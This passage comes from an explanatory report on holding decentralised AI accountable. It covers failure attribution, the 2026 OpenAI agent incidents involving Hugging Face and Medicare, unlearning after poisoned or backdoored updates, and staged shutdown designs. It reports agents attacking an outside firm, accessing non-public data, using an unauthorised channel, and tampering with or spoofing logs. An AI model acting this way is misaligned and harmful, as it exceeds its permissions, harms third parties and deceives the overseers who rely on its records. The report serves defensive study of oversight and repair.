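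A registry is least effective against people who are determined to avoid it. Agents created by other agents, as in Spore.fun, may have no owner to register. Hu and Rong also cite research suggesting that it is sometimes unclear whether an agent's identity should refer to the running copy, the model or the character that the model plays. If an identifier belongs to a running copy, the owner can delete that copy after a fraud and start an identical one under a new key.

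Services can limit the damage by refusing unregistered agents or requiring a deposit from them, but this doesn't help someone harmed through a service that did neither.

### Which agent made the mistake

Signatures can show that the booking agent sent the command, but not that it was at fault, because a third agent might have wrongly told it that Ben had changed his plans. Researchers call the search for the responsible agent and step *failure attribution*. It requires a judgement about causes, usually from a language model that reads the log.

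Researchers tracing a failure generally look for the earliest step whose error led to it. Finding the right agent is easier than finding the right step. In a log of 40 steps in which four agents each take ten turns, a random guess is right about the agent 25 per cent of the time and about the step 2.5 per cent of the time. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can identify the right agent but the wrong one of its steps.

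Who&When, the first benchmark for identifying which agent caused a failure and at which step, contains failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best of three methods identified the agent at fault in 53.5 per cent of cases and the decisive step in 14.2 per cent. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

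Methods that trace how errors spread have improved on this. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) claims the best step accuracy so far on Who&When's logs from both hand-built and automatically generated systems. But every method it tested was much worse at finding the step than at finding the agent. A version that relied on direct screening by a language model found the step in 19 per cent of cases from hand-built systems and 29 per cent of those from automatically generated ones.

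Reported accuracy is much higher on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), it contains 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks. Its makers planted errors in successful runs and kept only the runs that failed as a result. The labels are more reliable because nobody has to guess afterwards what went wrong. *DeFA* (2026), which links each step to its sources and later effects, found the exact faulty step in up to 80.3 per cent of the text-only runs.

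The rise from 14.2 to 80.3 per cent overstates the progress. On the same runs, a simple method called Step-by-Step found the right step in 66 to 72 per cent of cases, depending on the language model it used. DeFA beat the strongest competing method by 4 to 8.3 percentage points, so most of the difference from 2025 must come from the new benchmark and newer language models. A planted error in an otherwise successful run may also be easier to spot than one that develops naturally, and a saboteur would try to make the harmful step look ordinary. DeFA identified the type of error in only 34 to 41 per cent of cases.

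Some failures may have no single culprit. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that reasonable people often blame different steps, and that scoring against one correct answer makes language models look worse than they are. In its experiments, a model performed well when asked repeatedly and scored against a range of acceptable answers. In Ben's case, one could blame the third agent for the false message, the booking agent for not checking it, or the airline for accepting the command.

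All these results come from experiments. Even a method with 80 per cent accuracy identifies the wrong step one time in five. That accuracy is enough for deciding where an investigator should look first, but not for confiscating anyone's stake automatically.

### Two real traces, in July and August 2026

Two incidents at OpenAI are evidence of how long attribution takes in real use. In both, OpenAI ran the agents and could search their records without anyone else's permission.

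Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the incident on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data were affected. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual account activity. Staff connected this activity to the test, but not yet to Hugging Face.

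On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files from an account that the agents had used on an outside service. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which is based on an OpenAI talk, the company learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, and had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

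Attribution therefore came from comparing two companies' records, not from any system of agent identities. Many of OpenAI's agents shared a credential for an internal software server, so a log entry containing only that credential couldn't show which agent had acted. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work on 5 and 6 July, after an earlier incident on that server.

Earlier still, on 27 June, an alert had led staff to link suspicious activity to the same test, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs. OpenAI therefore knew internally in June where the activity came from, but didn't recognise how serious it was.

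Three outside investigators, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reprints the start of their report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, which excluded the June warnings from the main review.

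Their findings are a reason to be careful about using logs as evidence. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, writes in a summary that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and that some tried to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. It also reports that 700 agents joined the attack, which makes looking for one agent and one decisive step rather artificial.

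Tracing the Medicare incident took longer. On 19 June Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on government emails and messages, says OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, after searching billions of agent runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September. Staff saw the email the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

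| | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' actions | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| Victim knew of an incident | By 16 July | 11 September |
| OpenAI knew its agents were involved | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Days from first action to attribution | 9 | At most 54 |
| Days from first action to notification | 9 | 83 |

Hugging Face had noticed the attack and kept evidence that OpenAI could match with its own, whereas Services Australia had noticed nothing. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email. At least 29 of the 83 days passed after OpenAI had documented the incident. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* says the company attributed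 that delay to checking the facts. Kwon told the inquiry that it would have been better to notify those affected with partial information. Reporting such incidents was voluntary for companies when he spoke, but Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that Australia's government has since accepted a recommendation to make it compulsory.

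Detection can be faster when one company monitors everything. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed its records of the July incident through a newer monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test itself, on an incident it already understood. In a live case in September, the system flagged an agent's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

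Searching old records is much slower and more expensive. The week before Kwon appeared at the Australian inquiry, OpenAI said it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data with some 7,000 graphics chips, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. By the time of the hearing, it had notified over 100 organisations. A network of small owners would struggle to pay for such a search, and nobody could order all of them to keep their records or hand them over. If 1,200 different people had owned the agents in July, Hugging Face would still have found a server name and an outside account, but it would have had no single company to ask whose agents had used them.

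## Repairing a shared model after a harmful update

When investigators trace a fault to one participant, blocking that participant's key prevents further damage but leaves the existing damage in the weights. The other participants can try to train the damage away, estimate what the model would have been without the bad updates, return to an earlier checkpoint, or start again. They then have to persuade people to use the repaired version. Most evidence on repair comes from experiments with small models, while most ways of spreading a correction are supported by argument rather than experiments.

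### Why nobody can subtract the bad update

Suppose A, B and C train a model with a single weight, which starts at 0. The ideal weight for A's and B's data is 1, and in each round A and B propose moving halfway there from the current value. In round 1, they each propose +0.5 and C, an attacker, proposes −4. The average is −1, so the weight falls to −1. The network then blocks C. In round 2, A and B each propose +1, which brings the weight back to 0.

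Without C, round 1 would have ended at 0.5 instead of −1. It might seem that adding back the missing 1.5 would repair the model, but it doesn't:

| | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| With C's update | −1 | 0 |
| With C's update, then adding back 1.5 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Both rounds run again without C | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The subtraction misses the right answer by 0.75, as much as doing nothing, because most of what A and B proposed in round 2 repaired C's damage. Starting from 0.5, they would have proposed only +0.25 each. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020) call this problem forward coupling in *Federated Unlearning*. Each round starts from weights that already contain everyone's earlier updates, so later honest updates depend on the bad one.

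In this example, honest training halves the damage every round, so ten more rounds would leave almost nothing to repair. A backdoor can last much longer. If A's and B's data never exercise the affected weight, A and B propose no change to it and C's shift stays. Subtracting the shift would work for that one weight, but a large model has billions of weights that affect one another, and nobody can tell which ones will recover without subtraction.

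### Training the damage away

Corrective fine-tuning is the least demanding repair. The network keeps the current model and trains it further on clean data, perhaps with examples of the correct response to a known backdoor trigger. This requires no stored history, but it isn't guaranteed to work. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) reports that after a severe attack, a model may fail to regain its accuracy even after several clean rounds. The paper's remedy is to cancel any round that raises the loss beyond a set limit and return to the last approved checkpoint. This wastes only one round, but it won't catch a backdoor that leaves the ordinary loss unchanged.

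A departing participant can also help remove its own influence. *Federated Unlearning* (2022) has the participant train in reverse, raising the model's loss on its own data while keeping the model close to a reference built from the other participants' models. The remaining participants then run a few ordinary training rounds. In the paper's tests, the result was comparable to full retraining. This method would suit a hospital withdrawing its patients' records, but an attacker has no reason to cooperate and could use the request to submit another harmful update.

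### Estimating the run without the attacker

Researchers call the removal of a participant's influence *unlearning*. Most methods come from federated learning, in which a central server combines updates from participants who keep their data at home. FedEraser, the method that Liu and colleagues introduced, has the server store everyone's updates at regular intervals. To remove C, it goes back to a model from before C joined and asks the remaining participants for a short burst of new training. It then combines the length of each old update $U$ with the direction of the new one $\hat U$:

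$$\tilde U = \lVert U\rVert\,\frac{\hat U}{\lVert \hat U\rVert}$$

Storing every second round halves the work, and halving the local training halves it again, so Liu and colleagues expect a fourfold speed-up over retraining. They tested the method on small networks with a few layers each. However, reusing the old update lengths can bring back the error. In the example above, A's and B's second updates had a length of 1 because they were repairing damage. Reusing that length from the clean value of 0.5 gives 1.5, the same wrong answer as subtraction. A model with one weight is a harsh test because its updates can only go up or down, but the same distortion could affect larger models after a strong attack.

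FedRecover adjusts the length as well. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, store every shared model and every update, and estimate what each participant would have sent from the repaired weights:

$$\hat g = \bar g + H(\hat w - \bar w)$$

Here $\bar g$ is the stored update, $\bar w$ the shared weights the participant used to compute it, and $\hat w$ the repaired weights. $H$ measures how the participant's update changes as the weights change. In the example, $\bar g$ is 1, $H$ is −0.5 and the weights differ by 1.5, so the estimate is $1 - 0.75 = 0.25$, which is correct.

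In a real network, the server has to approximate $H$. It requests fresh updates from participants in the first few rounds, at regular intervals, at the end, and whenever an estimate looks suspiciously large. If every estimate is within $M$ of the true update, the repaired weights should be within $2M/\mu$ of those that retraining would give, where $\mu$ is the smallest curvature of the loss. The proof requires a convex (one-valley) loss, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks may not have one. If the loss is nearly flat in any direction, $\mu$ is close to zero and the bound is too large to be useful.

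In one test on handwritten digits, 40 of 100 participants planted a backdoor that succeeded every time. After the repair, it succeeded 1 per cent of the time, the same as after full retraining, and participants did 88 per cent less work on average than full retraining required.

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025), a later test by other researchers, confirmed FedRecover's good results on simple images. But on handwriting from many different people, accuracy ended 11 points below that of an unattacked run, and on small colour photographs 19 points below. Storing the updates for one digit-recognition run took about 200 gigabytes. In one comparison, retraining from scratch with the honest participants, using the same number of fresh updates, reached about 80 per cent accuracy, against 76 for FedRecover, which makes the storage hard to justify.

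Cao and colleagues found that FedRecover still worked when some attackers escaped detection, but Khan and colleagues later found that it worked less well. The later test is more relevant to a determined attacker because they designed updates specifically to fool the detector.

FedRecover would fit Covenant-72B poorly. Storing all the submitted updates would take about 270 terabytes, by the earlier estimate. Each update also includes values carried over from previous rounds, but FedRecover's formula assumes that an update depends only on the current weights and the participant's data. Participants also joined and left, and Khan and colleagues consider FedRecover unsuitable where people take part in only a few rounds.

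*Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (2026) introduces FAUN, a method that it claims repairs poisoned models effectively and efficiently. The survey *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) lists the reliability of stored updates as a remaining problem. It also warns that unlearning can make a model less accurate on rare patterns, which would matter to a hospital that specialises in an uncommon disease.

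### Removal without a server

If participants mix weights only with their neighbours, no server has a full history. Wu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning*, use the fact that repeated mixing spreads each participant's influence evenly. With $N$ participants, every copy eventually contains about $1/N$ of it. A participant who wants to delete $m$ of its $n$ examples computes a correction,

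$$x^{\Delta} = \frac{1}{n-m}\,H^{-1}\sum_{\text{deleted}}\nabla F$$

where $\nabla F$ is the gradient for a deleted example and $H$ is the curvature of the loss on the examples that remain. The participant adds random noise and sends the correction through the network, and everyone adds $1/N$ of it to their weights.

The noise makes a formal guarantee possible. For any set of possible models, the chance that the repair produces one of them is at most $e^{\epsilon}$ times the chance that retraining would, plus a small $\delta$, and the same bound holds with repair and retraining swapped. When $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are both small, an observer could hardly tell the repaired model from a retrained one. The proof again requires a convex loss. A full curvature matrix for a 72-billion-weight model would have about $5\times10^{21}$ entries, so repairing a large model would require the researchers'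 approximation, whose storage grows only in proportion to the number of weights.

In tests with ten participants, the method took up to 97 per cent less time than retraining. On small colour photographs it was less accurate than retraining, scoring 55.3 per cent against 59.0, and 45.1 against 51.7 when participants held different kinds of images.

One result suggests that removal was incomplete. When all participants deleted their images of the digit 0, the retrained model scored 77.7 per cent and the repaired model 84.0 per cent. Wu and colleagues treat the higher score as a success. But a model trained without zeros should misclassify every zero, and zeros make up about a tenth of the standard test images. If the test included zeros, the repaired model probably still recognised many of them.

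This method, too, relies on the departing participant to compute the correction that everyone else applies, so it is better suited to privacy requests than to sabotage.

### Returning to a checkpoint or starting again

Rollback means restoring a checkpoint from before the fault and redoing every round since. If a harmful update entered at round 4,500 and someone found it at round 5,000, the network would have to redo 500 rounds. Each round of Covenant-72B took 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication, so 500 rounds would take 7.4 days. Starting again from round 1 would take over 73 days.

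The honest updates from those 500 rounds are of little use, because participants computed them from the poisoned weights. Participants have to repeat the training and will probably expect to be paid again. They also have to restore or empty their local buffers and reset their optimisers' running averages, since both contain information from the poisoned rounds.

The network also needs a checkpoint from before the attack. Saving Covenant-72B's weights every 100 rounds would require about 14 terabytes over 5,000 rounds, and recovery could take as many as 100 extra rounds. Cao and colleagues point out that the server may not know when an attack began. If investigators know the backdoor's trigger, they can search for when it first appeared by testing saved checkpoints and halving the range each time, so six tests would be enough for 50 checkpoints. If the attacker built up the backdoor gradually,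 the earliest traces may be too weak for these tests to detect.

Undoing several harmful updates takes much more computation than undoing one. If nine occurred at random points in 5,000 rounds, the first would arrive around round 500 on average, and the network would have to redo about 90 per cent of the run. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) found the same problem when deleting training data from language models. Its system logs every small batch of text and replays training from a checkpoint without the deleted parts. On fixed single-chip setups, it reproduced the intended result bit for bit with models of up to 2.8 billion weights. It saved a lot of computation when the deleted text appeared late in training and close together, but widely scattered text required nearly a full replay.

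The table shows each repair applied to the fault at round 4,500. The figures for FedEraser and FedRecover assume that the network has a clean checkpoint from just before the fault. FedRecover's figure includes 20 fresh rounds at the start, one in every 20 after that and 5 at the end.

| Repair | What someone must have kept | New training | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective fine-tuning | Clean data | A few rounds, possibly many | None |
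| FedEraser | Updates from every second round | Equivalent to 125 rounds | None |
| FedRecover | Every shared model and update | About 48 rounds, plus the server's estimates | Close to retraining, if the loss has one valley |
| Rollback | A clean checkpoint and the training state | 500 rounds | Nothing from after the checkpoint remains |
| Full retraining | The first weights, the recipe and the data | 5,000 rounds | No influence from excluded participants |

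For a fault found this soon, rollback looks like the best choice. Approximate methods save at most a week and leave doubt about whether the fault is gone, though they become more attractive when the fault is old. Full retraining is the most thorough repair, but it gives any attacker who escaped detection 5,000 new chances to interfere.

### Checking that the removal happened

Rollback is fairly easy to verify if the network kept a log. Anyone can hash the restored weights and compare the result with the entry for round 4,500. They can then recompute each new average from the accepted updates and confirm that none came from the blocked key. They can't tell from the log whether the attacker has returned under a new key.

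Approximate removal has no such reference point. Wu and colleagues' guarantee applies to the procedure, including the noise, and nobody can confirm it by looking at the final weights. Participants would have to check the procedure by replaying it from committed inputs or asking for a cryptographic proof.

Testing the model's behaviour gives weaker evidence. If 300 prompts containing the trigger all produce normal answers, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the backdoor works less than 1 per cent of the time, because $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. But this applies only to triggers the tester thought to try. Wu and colleagues used a test that predicts whether a given example was in the training data. It was right about half the time, no better than chance. This result is encouraging, but a weak test would give the same result on a model that had retained everything.

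Removed behaviour can also return. Corrective fine-tuning may suppress a response without erasing the weights behind it, and later training could then weaken the suppression. Wu and colleagues prove that more training on the retained data can't undo a certified removal, but their proof doesn't cover ordinary corrective fine-tuning or cases where the poisoned text is still in the training pool. Old copies are another risk where neighbouring machines mix their weights. If one of ten machines is offline during the repair and rejoins with its old weights, mixing will eventually restore about a tenth of the original damage to every copy.

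### Getting people to use the corrected version

An operator can replace a faulty model on its own servers overnight. Without an operator, people choose between the faulty version and the corrected one, which may look worse because the rollback in the example leaves it 500 training rounds behind. Someone who has never encountered the backdoor may reasonably prefer the model with more training.

Signed releases at least let people identify each version. A release notice could contain the hash of the new weights, the hash of the version they replace, a version number and the signatures of several maintainers. Programs that run the model would reject unsigned weights and any version number lower than the latest they had seen, so an attacker couldn't present the faulty model as an update. To roll back, the maintainers would have to reissue the older weights under a higher version number, or these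 programs would reject them. Notices also need expiry dates so that an attacker can't keep a machine on the faulty version indefinitely by blocking the correction notice.

Many people will run whatever the standard program downloads, so the default setting probably matters more than the notice. If the program installs corrections automatically, a repair can reach most machines quickly, but so can a malicious release signed with stolen keys. Whoever controls the default also gains much of an operator's power, so the rules for approving a rollback have to cover changes to this program too.

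Participants who reject the correction can fork the model. If 12 of 20 participants accept a rollback and 8 continue from the faulty weights, each group trains with less computing power than before. Gauntlet's check on participants' weights would exclude the 8 from the corrected run, but they could set up their own validator. They might have a financial reason to do so if the rollback cancelled their earnings from the past 500 rounds. Paying for honest work in the discarded rounds would make a fork less likely, but it would also make the repair more expensive.

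### Copies that nobody can recall

Publishing weights puts them beyond the reach of any update system. Hu and Rong describe how people fine-tune, compress and merge a released model, or strip its safeguards, within days, producing versions that its creator cannot recall. A developer can delete the download page and publish a warning, but someone with a copy on their laptop may never notice either. Lidin and colleagues also released intermediate checkpoints of Covenant-72B. These help outsiders investigate a fault, but any that contained a backdoor would remain in circulation after a repair.

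To carry their work over to the corrected model, people who fine-tuned the faulty one could calculate how fine-tuning changed its weights and add the same change to the corrected weights. However, they trained that change from the faulty weights, so it may not suit the corrected ones, for the same reason that subtraction fails.

Developers can still try to find derived models and warn their owners. A hash identifies only exact copies, so a lineage test compares the models' weights. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a derived model's weights should be much closer to its parent's than to those of an independently trained model. If intermediate checkpoints are available, the test might also show whether someone copied the model before or after the harmful update. An owner who wants to hide the connection can reorder the network's internal units, which defeats a simple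 comparison without changing the model's behaviour.

When an owner offers only a chat service, investigators can't see the weights. They can use a fingerprint instead, a set of secret prompts to which the developers trained the original model to give unusual answers. Suppose there are ten prompts, each with a 1 per cent chance of producing the expected answer from an unrelated model and a 60 per cent chance of still working after fine-tuning:

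| Matches required | Derived models missed | False matches among a million unrelated models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 1.2% | About 114 |
| 5 of 10 | 17% | About 0.02 |

These figures are illustrative and assume that the prompts succeed or fail independently. They show why using a test that seems accurate on a few models could lead to false accusations against many owners in a large public collection. A strict threshold is better for accusing someone of breaking a licence. A lower one makes sense for a safety warning, because a false match only means a quick check for the owner.

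Fingerprints have practical problems in an open network. Someone has to keep the prompts secret, because an owner who learns them can train the model to stop giving the identifying answers. A fingerprint is a harmless backdoor, so a repair that removes hidden behaviours may also remove the fingerprint. A correct match shows only where a model came from, so investigators still have to test whether the fault is present.

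### Shared models that nobody can copy

A network could avoid uncontrolled copies by never giving anyone the whole model. Different participants would hold different parts and answer users' requests together. Long calls such a system a Protocol Model if any person or group would need at least as much computation to extract a usable version as to train it from scratch.

This would make repairs much easier to spread. Once the holders of each part had installed the correction, every user would get it, since there would be no private copies to update. A minority couldn't fork the model without the missing parts, and nobody acting alone could remove its safeguards. Long expects malicious fine-tuning to become less common because many participants would have to agree to it. Participants would also have a business reason to join, since outsiders couldn't take the finished model and serve it more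 cheaply.

Long defines the property and argues for its benefits, but leaves the technical design to later work. Splitting the layers among machines isn't enough to achieve it. Suppose a model is split into 16 stages, with eight machines holding each stage. If one party secretly runs 10 per cent of a large network's machines and the network assigns them at random, it has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of holding a copy of every stage. With 30 per cent, its chance is about 39 per cent. It can improve its chances by leaving and rejoining until it has seen every stage, unless the stored parts change so that old and new pieces don't fit together. Sybil identities make both approaches easier.

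A user might also train a smaller model on the network's answers. That copy would contain none of the original weights but could be good enough to compete. A convincing demonstration would therefore have to use a large model and withstand colluding participants and persistent users, while still letting honest machines join and leave.

Unextractable weights would also restrict oversight. An outside investigator couldn't download a suspicious model to test it privately or compare its weights with an earlier checkpoint. And if the participants refused to install a correction, nobody else could build a repaired version from the existing weights.

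## Limiting and stopping running systems in stages

Repairing a shared model can take a week or more, and the faulty version keeps running in the meantime unless someone limits or stops it. Without a central operator, this requires either many participants to cooperate or help from someone who controls something the system depends on, such as a credential, a server or a payment route. Blockchain networks have tried emergency stops with real money at stake, and some worked within an hour or two. Conclusions about AI systems rest mostly on argument, along with a few observations of self-funding agents.

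### The No-Off Problem

Long uses the term "No-Off Problem" for the difficulty of halting a model that many people run together. The model keeps working as long as the machines still online can hold all of it. Participants earn money from its use, so those who leave lose income, and newcomers have a reason to replace them. Long considers this the most serious long-term risk of jointly owned models, although he argues that joint ownership lowers the risks from advanced AI overall.

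According to Long, stopping such a model would require all participants to withdraw within a short time. That is slightly too pessimistic for a model split by layers. Suppose it has 16 stages with eight machines each. It stops as soon as any one stage has no machines left. If each owner obeys a call to disconnect with a probability of one half, independently of the others, the chance of emptying at least one stage is

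$$1-(1-0.5^8)^{16} \approx 0.06$$

If 90 per cent of owners obey, the model almost certainly stops. It may not stay stopped, because the remaining owners can reload the missing stage if anyone has kept a copy of its weights.

Long also describes a crude way for outsiders to halt a training run. If the network relies on spot checks and stakes, a government could repeatedly join, send harmful updates and accept the loss of its stakes. With the earlier figures of a 1 per cent audit rate and a $990 stake, 10,000 harmful updates would forfeit about $99,000 on average. Near-perfect checking that takes little compute would reject those updates. Long thinks outsiders might then have to use physical measures, such as disrupting communication lines.

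Better checks make it harder to stop a training run by sending bad updates, but that is a poor reason to leave the checks weak. Anyone with enough money could sabotage a harmless run the same way, and bad updates have no effect on a finished model that is already answering users. A network with strong checks therefore needs an authorised way to stop. Covenant-72B in effect had one during training, because its single validator could have stopped accepting updates.

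### A ladder of responses

Participants also need options between ignoring a fault and stopping everything. The table shows one possible design for a network that trains a shared model and lets agents use it. The guardians are seven people or organisations the participants have authorised to act in an emergency. The pause and shutdown times match what blockchain networks have achieved. The other settings are suggestions based on reasoning.

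| Response | Trigger | Who acts | How fast | Appeal | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | One failed check | Monitoring software | Seconds | A reviewer reads the participant's explanation | Expires after a clean period, like SENTINEL's strikes |
| Reduced weight or rate | Repeated failures | The validator, or the services an agent uses | Minutes, or the next training round | A second validator scores the work again | The limit rises in steps after clean results |
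| Quarantine | Evidence that one participant, agent or model version is doing harm | Any two guardians | Minutes | The other five guardians review it within a day | Ends after 24 hours unless they confirm it |
| Withdrawal of credentials | A confirmed quarantine or a stolen key | The credential's issuers | One credential lifetime | An outside arbitrator | The issuers approve a new key |
| Network-wide pause | Harm that is spreading or has no known source | Four of the seven guardians | 60–90 minutes | All participants can vote to end it | Ends after three days unless a vote extends it |
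| Permanent shutdown | A danger that no repair can remove | A vote of all participants, during a pause | Days to weeks | A waiting period before it takes effect | A new vote, if anyone has kept a checkpoint |

A reduced rate might limit the travel company's booking agent to 20 cancellations a day instead of 500. In quarantine, the agent could still read bookings but not change them. In joint training, the validator could halve the weight of a suspicious participant's updates, then exclude them from the average while someone examines them.

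If nobody knows where the harm is coming from, it may be better for the guardians to pause everything and then narrow the restriction than to escalate one step at a time. In December 2025, an attacker created counterfeit tokens on the Flow blockchain and extracted about $3.9 million (Elem and Talmon, 2026, *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*). Validators halted the whole network. The recovery left honest users' transactions in place and restricted only 1,060 addresses, under 0.01 per cent of all accounts.

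Elem and Talmon collected 705 blockchain failures and attacks from 2016 to 2026 and verified the details of 52 emergency interventions. Measures aimed at single accounts or features took a median of 90 minutes to contain the problem, compared with 114 minutes for measures that stopped a whole application or network. The narrower measures also had a higher median containment score, 25.8 per cent against 10.0. These results suggest that narrow measures need not be slower, but they don't prove that narrow measures work better, since people may save broad ones for the worst attacks.

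Who holds the power to act makes a bigger difference to speed. A fixed set of key-holders took a median of about 30 minutes, a council 60 to 90 minutes, and a vote days to weeks. Elem and Talmon weigh this against the drawbacks of giving a few people such power:

$$\text{expected cost} = K + \sum_h p_h\,(T d_h + B)$$

Here $K$ is the ongoing cost of having to trust whoever holds the power, $p_h$ the probability of emergency $h$, $T$ the time needed to contain it, $d_h$ the damage per hour and $B$ the disruption caused by the stop itself. Suppose a network expects one emergency a year that does $10,000 of damage an hour. The damage comes to $5,000 with key-holders who take 30 minutes, $12,500 with a council that takes 75 minutes and $720,000 with a three-day vote. If $B$ is the same for all three, the network should prefer the council to the key-holders if trusting the key-holders costs at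 least $7,500 a year more than trusting the council. Elem and Talmon warn that nobody can measure $K$ with much confidence, so the formula is more useful for setting out the trade-offs than for deciding between the options.

Permanent shutdown has little precedent. Elem and Talmon found no major blockchain application that had shut down completely by vote during a crisis. The lending system MakerDAO had a mechanism for doing so but has abandoned it. To shut down a shared model, issuers would stop renewing credentials, hosts would delete the weights and the standard program would stop loading them, but private copies would survive.

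### Credentials that need no recall

Withdrawing an ordinary credential means telling every service that might accept it. A service that can't reach the list of withdrawn credentials must either risk accepting a bad agent or turn away honest ones.

Short-lived credentials avoid this problem. Each one is valid for a short period, such as one hour, and the agent has to get a new one from the issuer before it expires. The issuer can stop the agent by declining to renew. Each service only has to check the credential's signature and expiry time. Nobody needs to find or recall the old credential, because every copy of it expires within the hour.

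With one-hour credentials, an agent keeps its access for an average of 30 minutes after the issuer decides to stop it. Ten-minute credentials cut the average to 5 minutes, but the issuer has to renew them six times as often. For a million agents, that means about 1,700 signatures a second instead of 280.

The drawback is that an outage at the issuer would stop every honest agent too. Having several issuers would help, but if any one of them could renew a credential, a harmful agent would need only one careless issuer. Requiring four of seven issuers to sign each renewal avoids both problems, if agents can request renewal well before their credentials expire.

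An issuer also has to deal with permissions an agent has already passed on. After a theft in November 2025, Sonic Labs froze the suspected attacker's addresses on its blockchain within two hours. According to Elem and Talmon, the attacker could still sign approvals that let an unfrozen address move the money, and 78.5 per cent of the funds were lost. An agent's delegations to other agents should therefore expire no later than its own credential.

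Expiry works only where somebody checks the credential. An airline can refuse an agent whose credential has run out, but a copy of the model on a private laptop can run without one. Developers could write a program that stops without a fresh credential, and attestation from sealed hardware could confirm that the check was present. But the owner of an ordinary computer could delete the check.

### How many guardians should have to agree

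Suppose each of the seven guardians is available and honest with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. If $m$ of them must agree, a needed pause succeeds with probability

$$\sum_{i=m}^{7}\binom{7}{i}\,0.9^i\,0.1^{7-i}$$

The last column of the table gives the chance that at least $m$ guardians are unavailable or dishonest. In the worst case, all of those guardians are hostile and could force a wrongful pause.

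| Guardians who must agree | Needed pause succeeds | Others could force a wrongful pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99.99% | 52% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 97.4% | 0.02% |
| 6 | 85.0% | Under 0.001% |

Requiring four or five of the seven guardians to agree looks sensible for a network-wide pause. If six must agree, the pause fails whenever two are asleep, unreachable or dishonest, but if one is enough, any hostile guardian can stop the network.

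Requiring fewer guardians can make sense for a narrower or shorter measure. With two guardians, as in the quarantine above, the chance of a wrongful quarantine could be as high as 15 per cent, but it would affect one participant for a day. Some blockchain services require different numbers of signatures for different measures. Liqwid, a lending service, gave its core team a "kill switch" that needs one signature and should halt part of the system within 5 to 15 minutes. A separate group of guardians can order a pause with four signatures.

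These figures depend heavily on the guardians being independent, which is doubtful. Guardians may work for the same company, live under the same government, use the same brand of hardware or rely on the same chat service to reach each other. If one company employs four of the seven, it can order a pause alone. In October 2024, attackers stole $50 million from Radiant Capital, another lending service, after compromising hardware wallets that held signing keys. Radiant's council took just under two hours to pause the service on several chains, and later removed more than one compromised signer.

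Even a small risk that affects several guardians at once can outweigh the risks in the table. If a shared fault makes all seven guardians unreachable 5 per cent of the time, the success rate with four signatures falls from 99.7 to 94.7 per cent. If one attacker controls four of the keys 2 per cent of the time, the chance of a wrongful pause rises from 0.3 to 2.3 per cent. Choosing guardians with different employers, countries and equipment would probably help more than adding an eighth who resembles the others.

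### Agents that can prevent one another's harm

Human guardians may be too slow for agents that act within seconds. A network can instead divide decisions so that several agents could each prevent harm. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) defines an agent as responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point in the process, it had a strategy that would have prevented the harm whatever the other agents did. A process has $k$-oversight if every harmful outcome has at least $k$ responsible agents.

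In their example, there are six factories and three lakes. The factories take turns, and each releases one load of pollution into one of the two lakes it can reach. Four factories can reach each lake, and its fish die only if all four use it. One agent controls the first three factories and another controls the last three. The first agent can protect the fish by putting one load in each lake, because only two of the remaining factories can reach any given lake, so no lake can receive more than three loads. The second agent can protect the fish in the same way. If the fish die, both agents had a chance to save them, so the process has two-oversight.

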